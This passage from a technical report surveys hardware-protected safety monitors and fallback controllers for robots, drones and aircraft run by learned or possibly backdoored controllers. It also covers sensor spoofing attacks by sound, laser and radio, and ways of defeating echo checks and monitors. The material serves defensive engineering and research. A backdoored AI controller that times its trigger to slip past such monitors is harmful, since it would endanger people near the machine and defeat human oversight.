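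Lerner's full design also uses a model of the physical process to predict whether the controller's present behaviour will break a limit later, and takes over before that happens. This matters for processes that respond slowly. Suppose a tank must not exceed 90 degrees, and its contents continue to warm by 8 degrees after the heater switches off. If the guard waits for a reading of 90, the tank will reach 98, so the guard needs to predict the extra warming and switch the heater off at 82. The same method can test a new version of the controller's software before that version runs the process.

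The prediction is only as accurate as the model, and Lerner assumes that accurate models are available. This brings back a little of the original problem, because a wrong model can now cause the guard to block or allow the wrong command. But the model of a heated tank may be only a few equations, which an engineer can test against measurements.

The thesis applies the approach to motor control and a robot. Its threat model covers malicious controller code, false firmware updates and interference with sensor and actuator links, but excludes physical attacks on the electronics.

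### Keeping the monitor running

Isolation protects a monitor's code and memory from change, but it does not make the processor run the monitor. If the main computer has to call the protected code before each check, malware can stop calling it. If the protected code has exclusive control of the motors, no new commands can then reach them, but they may continue with the last one. A rover driving at 2 metres per second when the calls stopped would keep going. CyFence's deadline check handles a controller that responds late, but it needs a timer that the attacker cannot switch off.

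In *GAROTA*, Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik (2021) present hardware that addresses this problem on very small processors. They point out that many roots of trust can prove that a device carried out an action but cannot ensure that it does so, because malware can discard the request.

In GAROTA, a trigger interrupts whatever the processor is doing and starts a trusted program. The trigger might be a timer running out, a network message arriving or a sensor crossing a threshold. Extra circuits prevent other software from disabling the interrupt, redirecting it or changing the trusted program. They also monitor the program while it runs. If anything interrupts the program or alters its data, the hardware resets the processor. The trusted program runs first after the restart, so malware cannot keep it from running by interfering.

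In one application, a device must sound an alarm when temperature or carbon dioxide exceeds a limit, even if malware controls all its other software. A brake could use the same kind of trigger. Aliaj and colleagues verified the protective circuits mathematically, but whoever writes the trusted program must ensure it is correct.

The program is guaranteed to run eventually, but the rover's monitor has to run in time to brake. If a reset and restart took half a second, a rover at 2 metres per second would travel a metre before the monitor could brake. The builder would have to add that distance to the braking limit or make the motors stop whenever the processor resets.

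*RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses timing on larger ARM processors. Normally the operating system's scheduler decides which program runs next, so an attacker who controls the operating system can deny the monitor processor time. RT-TEE's protected scheduler maintains timing guarantees for critical tasks even when the rest of the system is compromised, as co-author Chenyang Lu explains in the WashU news article *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* (2022). *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn't able to*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, presents a related project that adds a real-time scheduler to the software in TrustZone's secure world.

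Scheduling alone is not enough, because an attacker can also slow down the processor. In one drone example, malware lowered the processor's clock speed, so critical tasks no longer finished within the time reserved for them. The drone strayed more than 3 metres from its path and crashed into factory machinery. RT-TEE prevented this by blocking any reduction in clock speed while critical tasks were running.

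Protected code can also interfere with the main controller. If nothing may interrupt a check, the operating system may miss the regular signals it uses to keep time, so a builder has to keep each check short. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) addresses this timekeeping conflict.

The warehouse rover's monitor has its own processor, so the main computer cannot take processing time from it. That processor could still crash or lose power. A relay like the one described earlier can guard against this by cutting motor power whenever the monitor's regular signal stops.

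### Choosing the safe action

Contego-TEE can ignore a bad command, which leaves the actuator following the last accepted one, or send a safe command instead. Ignoring the command is often enough for a syringe pump, where the danger is an extra dose. For the warehouse rover, the monitor has to send a braking command, because if the last accepted command was "2 metres per second, straight on", the rover would keep following it into the pallet.

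A complete stop is sometimes unnecessary. If the rover has 1.2 metres of clear floor and the main controller asks for 2 metres per second, the monitor could cap the speed at 1.7, which would still leave room to stop under the braking figures used earlier. The monitor would recalculate the cap with each new reading, so the rover would slow down as it approached the pallet. Capping the speed causes fewer sudden stops, but it makes the trusted program a little more complicated.

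An aircraft has no equivalent of a brake, and Hasan and Mohan warn that ignoring commands for long may crash an aerial vehicle. They propose instead a safe propeller speed based on the vehicle's current state. Choosing that speed requires reliable readings of tilt, altitude and other quantities, so all of those sensors need protection. The fallback also becomes a small flight controller that engineers have to verify, and it can still recover the aircraft only from some states. A drone that is already tilting steeply close to the ground may have no safe command left, so the monitor has to intervene earlier.

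Longari and colleagues suggest shutting down more complex machines, such as robots that work alongside people, when the right countermeasure varies from moment to moment. This is simple to implement, but cutting the power is not always safe. An arm without mechanical brakes may drop what it is holding, and a chemical reactor may overheat if its cooling pumps stop. For each machine, the builder has to find an action that is safe in every state in which the monitor might take over. If no single action qualifies, the fallback needs several, along with a protected way to choose between them.

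### Handing control back

In the simulated braking tests, the backup controller kept control until the end of the manoeuvre. A warehouse rover has to go back to work at some point, but returning control as soon as the rover is inside its safe envelope again can cause problems.

Suppose the monitor brakes at 2 metres per second with 1.5 metres to the pallet. The limit allows for a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, but this time the brakes respond after 0.05. When the rover has slowed to 1 metre per second, it has 0.65 metres left and needs only 0.55. The monitor returns control to the main controller, which still cannot detect the pallet and accelerates. The monitor then brakes again, so the rover approaches the pallet in a series of jerks.

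A better rule would keep the fallback in control until the rover has stopped, then require more room than the envelope's minimum before the rover can move forward again. The main controller also needs the reason for the stop, or it may plan the same route again. The monitor could send it the distance reading as a warning, so that it could plan a way around the pallet. The monitor would keep its own copy of the reading and continue to check every command.

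Returning control to the main controller once the distance is safe works when the system occasionally misses a pallet. It is less suitable after an attack, because a safe distance does not show that the main controller has recovered. In the TrojanWorld experiments, some hijacks continued after their trigger was gone. Restarting the main computer from signed files may remove malware that arrived after installation, but it would reload any backdoor in the signed world model.

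The protected side therefore has to decide when to return control, and a request from the main computer should not be enough. One reasonable policy would return control automatically after a single stop but lock the rover after, say, three overrides in an hour. A person would then have to inspect it and release the lock with a physical key. A lower limit would send staff out more often to rovers that stopped for hanging tape, while a higher one would give an attacker more attempts.

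## How well do such checks work with learned controllers?

CyFence and Contego-TEE supervised conventional controllers, which engineers can describe with a few equations or rules. Several newer projects supervise neural networks instead. These networks choose actions directly and do not predict future states as a world model does. The results are still relevant to world models because the Simplex argument does not depend on how a controller chooses its commands.

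### Two operating systems on one chip

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, ran a neural network and its safety monitor in separate domains on the same chip. A hypervisor gives each domain its own processor cores, memory and devices. One domain runs the network under ordinary Linux, which the design treats as untrustworthy. The other runs the safety monitor and the fallback controller, and only that domain can drive the motors.

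The isolation depends on CLARE, a commercial hypervisor. The experiments did not include attempts to break out of the Linux domain. Some of the paper's authors declare equity in the company that makes CLARE.

The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a standard laboratory device in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a rod swings freely from the arm's end. The controller must move the arm to keep the rod balanced upright. The protected domain measures both angles, calculates how fast they are changing, and sends these four numbers to the network. The network, which has only 769 parameters, returns a motor command.

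The switching rule uses an instability index:

$$I(x) = x^{\mathsf T} P x$$

$x$ is the list of four numbers, measured as deviations from perfect balance. Nesti and colleagues calculated the matrix $P$ so that the fallback controller should be able to recover the rod from any state with an index below 1. When the index reaches 1, the fallback takes over and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, an index of 0.1 corresponds to a deviation about a third of the way from balance to the limit. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the rapid switching described earlier.

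This rule checks only the present state, while the Simplex condition described earlier also covers every state that could follow the next command. The team acknowledges that a full guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They left out this prediction because each control cycle was short on time and because the fallback can probably recover from more states than the formula allows. In simulation, they varied the pendulum's parameters by 5% and found no state inside the limit from which the fallback could not recover.

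That is reasonable protection against a network that makes occasional mistakes. But an attacker who controlled the network could wait until the rod was close to the limit and then send the most harmful command available, so a design meant to resist attacks should include the prediction.

In the published example, a strong push disturbs the pendulum and the network drives it towards instability. The fallback restores the balance, and the network then resumes control. The paper does not report how many pushes the team tried. Across 10,000 samples, sending the state to the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period. If Linux misses the deadline, the monitor detects that no fresh command has arrived. A full world model would take much longer to run than this tiny network, so meeting the deadline could become a serious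 problem on a machine this fast.

### A rover in a corridor

The second machine was much more like the warehouse rover. It was a small wheeled robot with a camera and a lidar, and it had to drive along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. The protected domain controlled the lidar and the motors, while the Linux domain controlled the camera. Each lidar scan became three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. The monitor compared these with three safety zones:

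| Position of the nearest obstacle | What the protected domain does |
|---|---|
| Outside all zones | Passes on the network's command unchanged |
| Zone 1 | Limits the speed to 1.5 m/s |
| Zone 2 | Limits the speed to 1 m/s |
| Zone 3, the closest | Stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop |

The network steered using the same three lidar distances as the check, and it received them from the protected domain. The camera served only to detect a QR code at the end of the corridor. The check computed and acted independently of the controller, but both relied on the same lidar data. The experiment also did not test the warehouse rover's central case, in which the range sensor detects a pallet that the camera-based model has missed.

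To test the zones, Nesti and colleagues replaced the network's output with a constant command to drive toward a wall at nearly the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second. The zones slowed the rover and stopped it before it reached the wall. In another test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds.

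They also simulated an attack over the Linux domain's internet connection that doubled the network's output, raising the top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more and entered zones 1 and 2, where the monitor limited its speed, but it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. The team concedes that this might not count as a proper cyber-attack. The network was still steering to avoid the walls, so the constant command to drive at a wall better approximates a hijacked controller.

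An attacker might exploit the small size of the side zones. The team kept them small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They justify this partly by the network's speed limit of 1 metre per second, but that limit is in the Linux domain, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover came through that run safely, but a monitor's safety margins shouldn't depend on a limit that the untrusted side can change.

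The rover's protected domain was also larger than a builder would want. It ran a reduced version of Linux, the robotics middleware ROS 2 and suppliers' hardware drivers. The team reports that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The pendulum's protected domain used a small real-time operating system and needed only one processor core, which is closer to the small, checkable program that Simplex calls for.

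### A small network that makes the final choice

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split the learned controller in two. In their framework, FEARL, a large model turns inputs such as images and a written instruction into a context vector, a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small neural network then chooses the action using this vector and readings from dedicated safety sensors. The small network has only two layers of 32 units each, so existing software can analyse it mathematically, while the large model is far too big for such analysis.

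In the indoor navigation task, the safety sensor is a lidar that reports 11 distances across the robot's front. Five rules forbid certain actions near obstacles. For example, if the three middle distances are 20 centimetres or less, the robot must not drive forward. The simulated robot moves at most about 6 centimetres per step, so the rule applies roughly three steps before contact.

The property to prove has this form:

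$$s \in R \ \Rightarrow\ S(s, z) \notin U_R \quad \text{for every } z \in [-1, 1]^{k}$$

Here $s$ is the sensor reading, $z$ is the context vector of $k$ numbers, and $S$ is the small network. The set $R$ contains readings for a given situation, such as "obstacle close ahead", and $U_R$ is the set of actions forbidden in that situation.

Corsi and colleagues note that such a property holds even if the large model hallucinates. The same reasoning applies to a backdoor. A poisoned large model can influence the action only through $z$, and the model's last step forces every number in $z$ into the range from −1 to 1, so the proof covers any vector the trigger can produce. The proof also holds if the attacker interfered with training, because it applies to the small network's finished weights.

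This works only if the small network is intact, the sensor readings are correct, and the protected side enforces the range of $z$ itself. Without that range check, an attacker who controls the large model's computer could send a value of 50, which the proof does not cover. FEARL does not use protected hardware, so an attacker with that much access might be able to rewrite the small network as well. Even if all three conditions hold, a poisoned model could still send the robot to the wrong destination by a safe route.

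### What the certificate covers

Corsi and colleagues established the property above only for part of the input space, and only with a statistical guarantee. Their verification software divides the possible inputs into box-shaped regions and certifies those that appear safe. They aim for 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. For inputs outside the certified regions, a separate program called a shield checks the proposed action and replaces it if a rule forbids it.

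From this they derive a bound on the share of steps, $\beta$, in which the shielded robot breaks a rule:

$$\beta \le \rho \, \bar{d} \, \mu$$

Here $\rho$ is the 0.5%, $\mu$ is the certified share of the input space, and $\bar{d}$ measures how concentrated the robot's inputs are. $\bar{d}$ is 1 if the robot encounters all possible inputs equally often, and 100 if its inputs are spread evenly over just one hundredth of the input space.

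In one version of the indoor task, $\mu$ is 0.789, so the bound is 0.4% when $\bar{d}$ is 1 but 39% when $\bar{d}$ is 100. That version has 11 distances and 12 context numbers, and a robot will encounter only a tiny part of that large space, so the bound alone gives little assurance.

The certificate gives even less assurance against an attacker, who could train the large model to produce vectors that fall in the remaining unsafe regions. Running the shield at every step would be a simple remedy. With three possible actions and five rules, this would take very little time, and the result would not depend on $z$. The certificate would still be useful as an estimate of how often the shield needs to intervene.

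The simulated results below are averages over three training runs. The second indoor version uses SmolVLA, a ready-made vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Task | Certified volume | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
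| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

The shielded robots committed no violations in any task. Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, which is fair for three of the four rows. With SmolVLA, though, success fell by about 12 percentage points, even though the shield changed only 1.13% of the actions, or about six in a 500-step episode. The SmolVLA version also had a larger certified volume than the custom one, so a large certified volume doesn't ensure that the shield will preserve the robot's performance.

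In the playground and outdoor tasks, the simulator supplied the safety reading, which was the robot's position (and, outdoors, its heading). A position reading can keep a robot inside a boundary, but it can't reveal a pallet left in the way. Only the indoor tasks used a check similar to the warehouse rover's.

### Eighteen runs on a real robot

The physical test used a Stretch 2 robot in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. This version had no camera view of the space. The large model processed only the written instruction, an external tracking system supplied the robot's position, and lidar detected obstacles. The certified volume was 77.1%, at a lower confidence of 97.6%.

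In 18 episodes with the shield, the physical robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes. The difference is encouraging, but 18 episodes without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, about seven times the highest rate in simulation.

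During these tests, the tracking system once gave the robot's main controller a wrong position, but the robot kept avoiding obstacles because the shield used only the lidar. This is what an independent check is supposed to do, although the fault was an accident rather than an attack.

When a lidar ray had no valid reading, the software assigned it the maximum distance of 3 metres, which the shield treats as clear space. This would be risky on a faster machine. The warehouse rover's monitor would have to stop the rover instead.

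The software also averaged each distance over three to five scans, at about ten scans per second. Suppose a box lands 0.1 metres ahead, where the lidar previously measured 3 metres. After four scans, a five-scan average is still 0.68 metres, and it falls below the 0.2-metre threshold only at the fifth scan, after about half a second. The warehouse rover would travel a metre in that time at 2 metres per second.

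### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this kind of safeguard run-time assurance. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) describe an early plan for using it with a neural network on a full-size aircraft in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*. They analysed a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, in which a network would steer one aircraft into formation with another. They cite an estimate that proving an autonomous controller safe through testing alone could take hundreds of billions of hours.

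Their plan had several layers of protection. The first was a filter that changes the network's command as little as possible:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } B_i(x, u) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the network outputs, $x$ is the state of the aircraft, and each $B_i$ represents a limit, such as the minimum distance between the aircraft. If the network's command satisfies every limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends the closest command that satisfies them all. Like the warehouse rover's braking limit, these limits have to account for speed.

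If the filter failed, safety trips would switch off the experimental controls and return the aircraft to its normal flying behaviour. A safety pilot on board could also take over at any time. Hobbs and colleagues examined how each command in this arrangement could cause harm, for example by coming too late or lasting too long. Their study produced safety requirements for a flight test but involved no flying.

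In a later simulation, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a similar filter over a neural-network controller. The simulated aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. It started out flying towards another aircraft, and the filter had to steer it away.

A related filter has since flown on the real X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the filter repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. The closer this path comes to a limit, the more the filter blends the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's command. Near the limit, the backup can replace the command entirely.

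The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, g-forces and the permitted area. The aircraft stayed within these limits in every test, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The filter supervised a human pilot, so the flights do not directly show how it would handle a neural network. But a pilot who is trying to break the limits is a harder test than a network that makes occasional mistakes.

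The Air Force has also let neural networks fly the X-62A. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, 21 test flights led to simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The aviation news outlet The Air Current reports that the X-62A's safety trips monitor more than 200 limits, and that this 1990s system didn't change when the Air Force added machine learning. An old safety system could therefore supervise a new kind of controller without a redesign, which is one of the main attractions of Simplex.

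More recently, a learned controller on the X-62A intercepted a real aircraft 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The controller used live data from an infrared sensor to locate the target, so the sensor did not provide an independent check. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that a parallel programme tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within set limits, but gives no results for the rules.

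All X-62A test flights carry a human safety pilot, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. The flights therefore cannot show how safe the automatic protections would be without the pilot.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises human pilots, has the best operational record. It predicts an aircraft's path and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. This can save a pilot who has become disoriented or lost consciousness during a hard turn.

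Before the system entered service, testers flew 141 hours and recorded about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page has a date, so one count may be more recent.

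These rescues are strong evidence that a simple automatic override can work in daily use, but weaker evidence that it would work against a poisoned controller. An attacker could design a backdoor to act when recovery is hardest, while an unconscious pilot does not choose the moment. Auto GCAS also relies on GPS and a stored terrain map to locate the ground, so it cannot detect an obstacle missing from the map.

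### The missing combination

The table compares the tests on the features that matter for an independent check. "Not established" means the evidence above does not settle the point.

| Test | Separate sensor for the check | Protected hardware | Attacked model | Attacked sensor | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover (Nesti and colleagues) | Protected lidar, but the network used the same readings | Domains separated by a hypervisor | No, only a doubled output | No | Yes, in one corridor |
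| FEARL (Corsi and colleagues) | Lidar indoors, robot's position in other tasks | No | No | No | Yes, 18 shielded episodes |
| Flight filter (Singletary and colleagues) | Not established | Not established | No, a human pilot tried to break the limits | Not established | Yes, five flights |
| Learned controllers on the X-62A | Not established | Safety trips, but resistance to attackers not established | Not established | Not established | Yes, with a safety pilot |

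None of these tests is known to have used a hardware-protected sensor to check a backdoored world model. In their poisoning studies, Riaño and colleagues and Huang and colleagues built backdoored world models but did not give the simulated machines an independent sensor that could stop them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for robot models, lists unified run-time safety architectures among the field's open problems.

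The components for a combined test already exist. A team could install a poisoned world model in the Linux domain of a rover like Nesti's, let it steer by the camera, and reserve the lidar for the protected domain. They could then place the trigger in view and compare collisions with the monitor on and off. Counting needless stops in the same runs would show how much the monitor reduced the rover's useful work.

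## What if the sensor itself is deceived?

The rover's safety monitor can react to a pallet only if the bumper sensor detects the pallet's echo. Suppose an attacker's ultrasound drowns out that echo, and the sensor reports 9 metres of clear floor when the pallet is 0.9 metres ahead. The protected hardware still gives the false reading a valid signature, because the signature protects the reading only after it is digitised.

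In a transduction attack, someone aims sound, light or radio energy at a sensor so that it reports a false value. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) write in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that the step from a physical quantity to an analogue signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". A monitor can't challenge a physical object such as a pallet the way it can challenge a chip, because the object holds no secret key.

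### Sound on motion sensors

A chip-sized gyroscope measures rotation using a tiny, constantly vibrating mass that moves sideways when the chip turns. Sound at the structure's resonant frequency also shakes the mass, and the chip registers this as rotation.

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) played sound from an ordinary speaker at 15 gyroscope models and found that seven resonated. They then fixed a small speaker 10 centimetres above the gyroscope on each of two home-built drones and switched it on in flight. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The other kept flying normally. Its gyroscope resonated only on the axis that measures heading, and the drone also had a magnetometer, which measures heading from the Earth's magnetic field.

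An attacker could rarely attach a speaker to the target. Son and colleagues calculated that a very powerful loudspeaker might work from about 37 metres, but did not test this. A column in Communications of the ACM describes an easier attack on phones, in which an online video plays sound through the phone's own speaker that can control its accelerometer.

*Siren Song* (2025), which reports successful attacks on the accelerometers in virtual-reality headsets, models the effect as a simple sum:

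$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A \cos(2\pi F t + \phi)$$

Here $s(t)$ is the true acceleration, $\hat{s}(t)$ is the measured one, and the last term is the vibration that the sound causes, with strength $A$, frequency $F$ and phase $\phi$. The chip measures only at intervals, so if the vibration completes a whole number of cycles between measurements, every measurement falls at the same point in the cycle. The vibration then looks like a steady acceleration, which averaging can't remove. A false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared would, after ten seconds, put a rover's estimated speed off by 1 metre per second and its estimated position off by 5 metres.

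Sound can also mislead a camera. *Banshee* (2026) demonstrates an attack on a commercial drone's gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps the camera steady. The sound shifts the gimbal in a direction the attacker chooses, so the camera captures genuine images while pointing the wrong way, and the tracking software loses its target or follows a different one.

### Light on lidar and cameras

A lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker's laser can create ghost objects by adding false reflections, or hide real objects by swamping their reflections. Until recently, researchers had shown these attacks only indoors or at walking pace.

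In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested lidar spoofing on a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Their roadside device found and tracked the lidar on the car's roof from about 110 metres away. The team counted how often the detection software missed a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The car carried the lidar but did not drive itself.

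The table gives the share of misses for two recent lidars, with the attack figures taken at 60 kilometres per hour. The team used a stronger attack on the AT128 because it has a feature meant to reject other lidars' pulses.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
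| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The Horizon result is clear because the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away, and the car needs that distance to brake from that speed, without counting reaction time. The AT128 result is harder to interpret because the software often missed the pedestrian even without an attack, and at 20 to 30 metres the attack made no visible difference.

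The team also attacked a vehicle driving itself, but at much lower speeds and with an older lidar. At 5 kilometres per hour, the vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car. In another test, at 15 kilometres per hour, the attackers projected a ghost wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

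Attackers don't always need a laser to deceive a lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirrors can mislead spinning lidars by redirecting their pulses. The road tests took place at low speed in clear, dry weather, so they don't show how well the attack works in rain.

Many vehicles also use lidar to find their own position by matching each scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three common matching algorithms. This attack often failed in places with many distinctive shapes, such as city streets and building interiors. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this limit by moving the false points in a coordinated way from scan to scan. The newer attack could therefore matter for a warehouse rover that navigates by lidar, but it would not directly affect a monitor that measures only the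 distance ahead.

Light can fool a camera more simply. A bright lamp can wash out part of the image, and a projector can add shapes to the scene. *Banshee* lists an earlier attack, AttrackZone, in which a projector made tracking software lose its target.

### Radio on satellite navigation

Navigation satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, so their signals are weak when they reach the ground. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) distinguishes jamming, where a strong signal blocks the real ones, from spoofing, where fake signals lead the receiver to calculate a wrong position, speed or time. Jamming is easier to handle because the receiver stops producing a position, and the machine can switch to another method. A spoofed receiver still gives a position and may show no sign of trouble.

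The same paper reports massive jamming and spoofing in Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic countries. It also repeats the claim that Iran captured a US drone in 2011 by spoofing its navigation signals, but it cites only a website's list of incidents, which is weak support for such a specific claim.

Using several receivers does not necessarily help detect spoofing. Suppose a group of drones checks its satellite positions by comparing the distances between them. If an attacker shifts every drone's position by 50 metres in the same direction, those distances stay the same and the check passes. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot and looks to absolute anchors, which are references to a fixed position outside the group. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for the spoofer in the raw signals.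 Parallax could reveal the spoofer because a nearby transmitter lies in a noticeably different direction from each drone, while a satellite does not.

Radio waves can also disturb sensors that don't use radio, because their wires act as antennas. In a demonstration shown in Communications of the ACM, radio waves made a thermocouple, a common temperature sensor, read −1,409 °F. A simple limit on plausible values would catch that reading, which is far below absolute zero, but would miss a false reading of 70 °F.

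### Failures without an attacker

A sensor can be just as wrong when nobody is interfering with it. The rover's ultrasonic sensor calculates distance using the speed of sound, which is about 343 metres per second at 20 °C and 319 at −20 °C. If it was calibrated for a 20 °C warehouse, it will read 1.5 metres in a −20 °C cold store when the pallet is really about 1.4 metres away. This error alone uses up the 0.1 metres that the braking limit allows for sensor error. The rover can correct for the cold with a thermometer, but the thermometer then needs protection too.

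Drift is slower. If the sensor's error grows by a millimetre a week, it will take about two years to reach 0.1 metres, and no single day's readings will look odd. Regular tests against a wall at a known distance would reveal the drift.

A sensor saturates when the true value lies outside the range it can report. A low sun turns part of a camera image plain white. Range sensors also have a minimum distance, which was 20 centimetres for the sonar Son and colleagues used to record their drone's height. A missing reading can therefore mean the rover is almost touching the pallet.

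Dirt and fog can cause a sensor to report a false obstacle or miss a real one. Fog droplets may return a laser pulse early, so the aisle looks blocked, or scatter so much light that nothing comes back from the pallet. A builder can also put a working sensor in the wrong place. A sensor 10 centimetres above the floor measures the clear space under a table while the top of the rover hits the tabletop.

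Industrial plants have similar problems. In Control Global's *The unaddressed cyber frontier* (2025), the control-systems consultant Joe Weiss recalls cracks in the pump shafts of nuclear plants that went unnoticed because the plants had the wrong type of vibration sensor. He also describes a large factory where, in 2022, the operators' displays showed normal performance because they filtered out the fast variations in the raw signals that revealed failed sensors and badly set valves. Weiss does not name the plants, so his cases can illustrate how sensors fail but not how often.

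An attack differs from an accidental failure mainly in its timing. Fog is no more likely to appear when the rover is about to hit something, but an attacker who has placed a visual trigger for the world model's backdoor in the aisle can time the sensor's failure for that moment. If the rover is moving at half a metre per second, the attacker needs to suppress the bumper sensor's signal for less than two seconds.

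### Shielding and filtering

The simplest defence is to keep the unwanted energy out. When Son and colleagues put paper, acrylic, aluminium or foam between the speaker and the gyroscope, about 24%, 16% and 60% of the disturbance remained on the three axes. That reduction may be too small, because in their simulation 37% of the recorded disturbance was enough to swing the motor commands between their limits, although the simulation scaled all three axes together.

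Changing how a sensor is attached can also help. After researchers reported the weakness in its accelerometers, one manufacturer told customers how to mount the circuit board so it would vibrate less near the sensor. But Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *Un-Rocking Drones* that shielding, circuit changes and changes to the sampling rate all require new or modified hardware, so they don't directly help machines already in use.

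Shielding against radio interference also has limits. Lidars go through strict electromagnetic compatibility tests, yet *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that deliberate radio interference could get into their light receivers, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts.

These measures work best against energy the sensor doesn't need. A gyroscope doesn't need sound, so a builder can wrap it in foam. The rover's bumper sensor relies on ultrasound, so foam over it would block the pallet's echo along with the attack. A filter that passes only the sensor's own frequency would also pass an attacker's signal at that frequency.

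### Checking the echo

An active sensor, such as a lidar or the rover's ultrasonic sensor, sends out a signal and measures what comes back. PyCRA, a scheme from 2015, tests for spoofing by having the sensor skip its pulse at random moments. No echo should return when the sensor sends nothing, so any signal it picks up then must have another source.

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) found a way round this in *Sampling Race*. The sensor examines the incoming signal only at intervals, so an attacker with faster equipment can notice the missing pulse and stop transmitting before the sensor next checks. The team built PyCRA's test into a medical drop counter, which uses a beam of light to count the drops in an infusion, and defeated the test with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple electrical parts. They concluded that no robust defence of this kind existed for active sensors in general. A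 faster sensor makes the attack harder, but the attacker can also buy faster equipment.

Newer lidars use related methods, which their makers added to stop lidars from interfering with each other. Some randomize the timing of their pulses. Sato and colleagues say this defeats attacks that depend on predicting where the lidar will scan next, including the one that created the ghost wall. Others send pulses in pairs, vary the gap between the two, and accept only reflections with the same gap.

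The attack on the AT128 got past the pulse pairs by firing so many pulses that some had the right gap by chance. A longer code would be harder to match, but the extra pulses would add laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Splitting the same total power among more pulses would shorten the lidar's detection range.

Flooding the lidar to hide an object replaces the real points with a random scatter, which Sato and colleagues think software could recognise fairly easily. The rover's monitor could then treat the sensor as failed and stop the rover. The attacker could no longer cause a collision this way, but could still force the rover to stop.

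### Sensors based on different physics

The drone that survived the sound attack had a second source for the affected measurement that worked on a different principle. Nagata and colleagues use the same idea against lidar spoofing. Their defence tracks the vehicle's movement with motion sensors and compares the result with the position from the lidar. In their tests, it detected the attacks and reduced the position error. An attacker who knew about the defence would also have to disturb the motion sensors, perhaps with sound, and keep the two false movements consistent.

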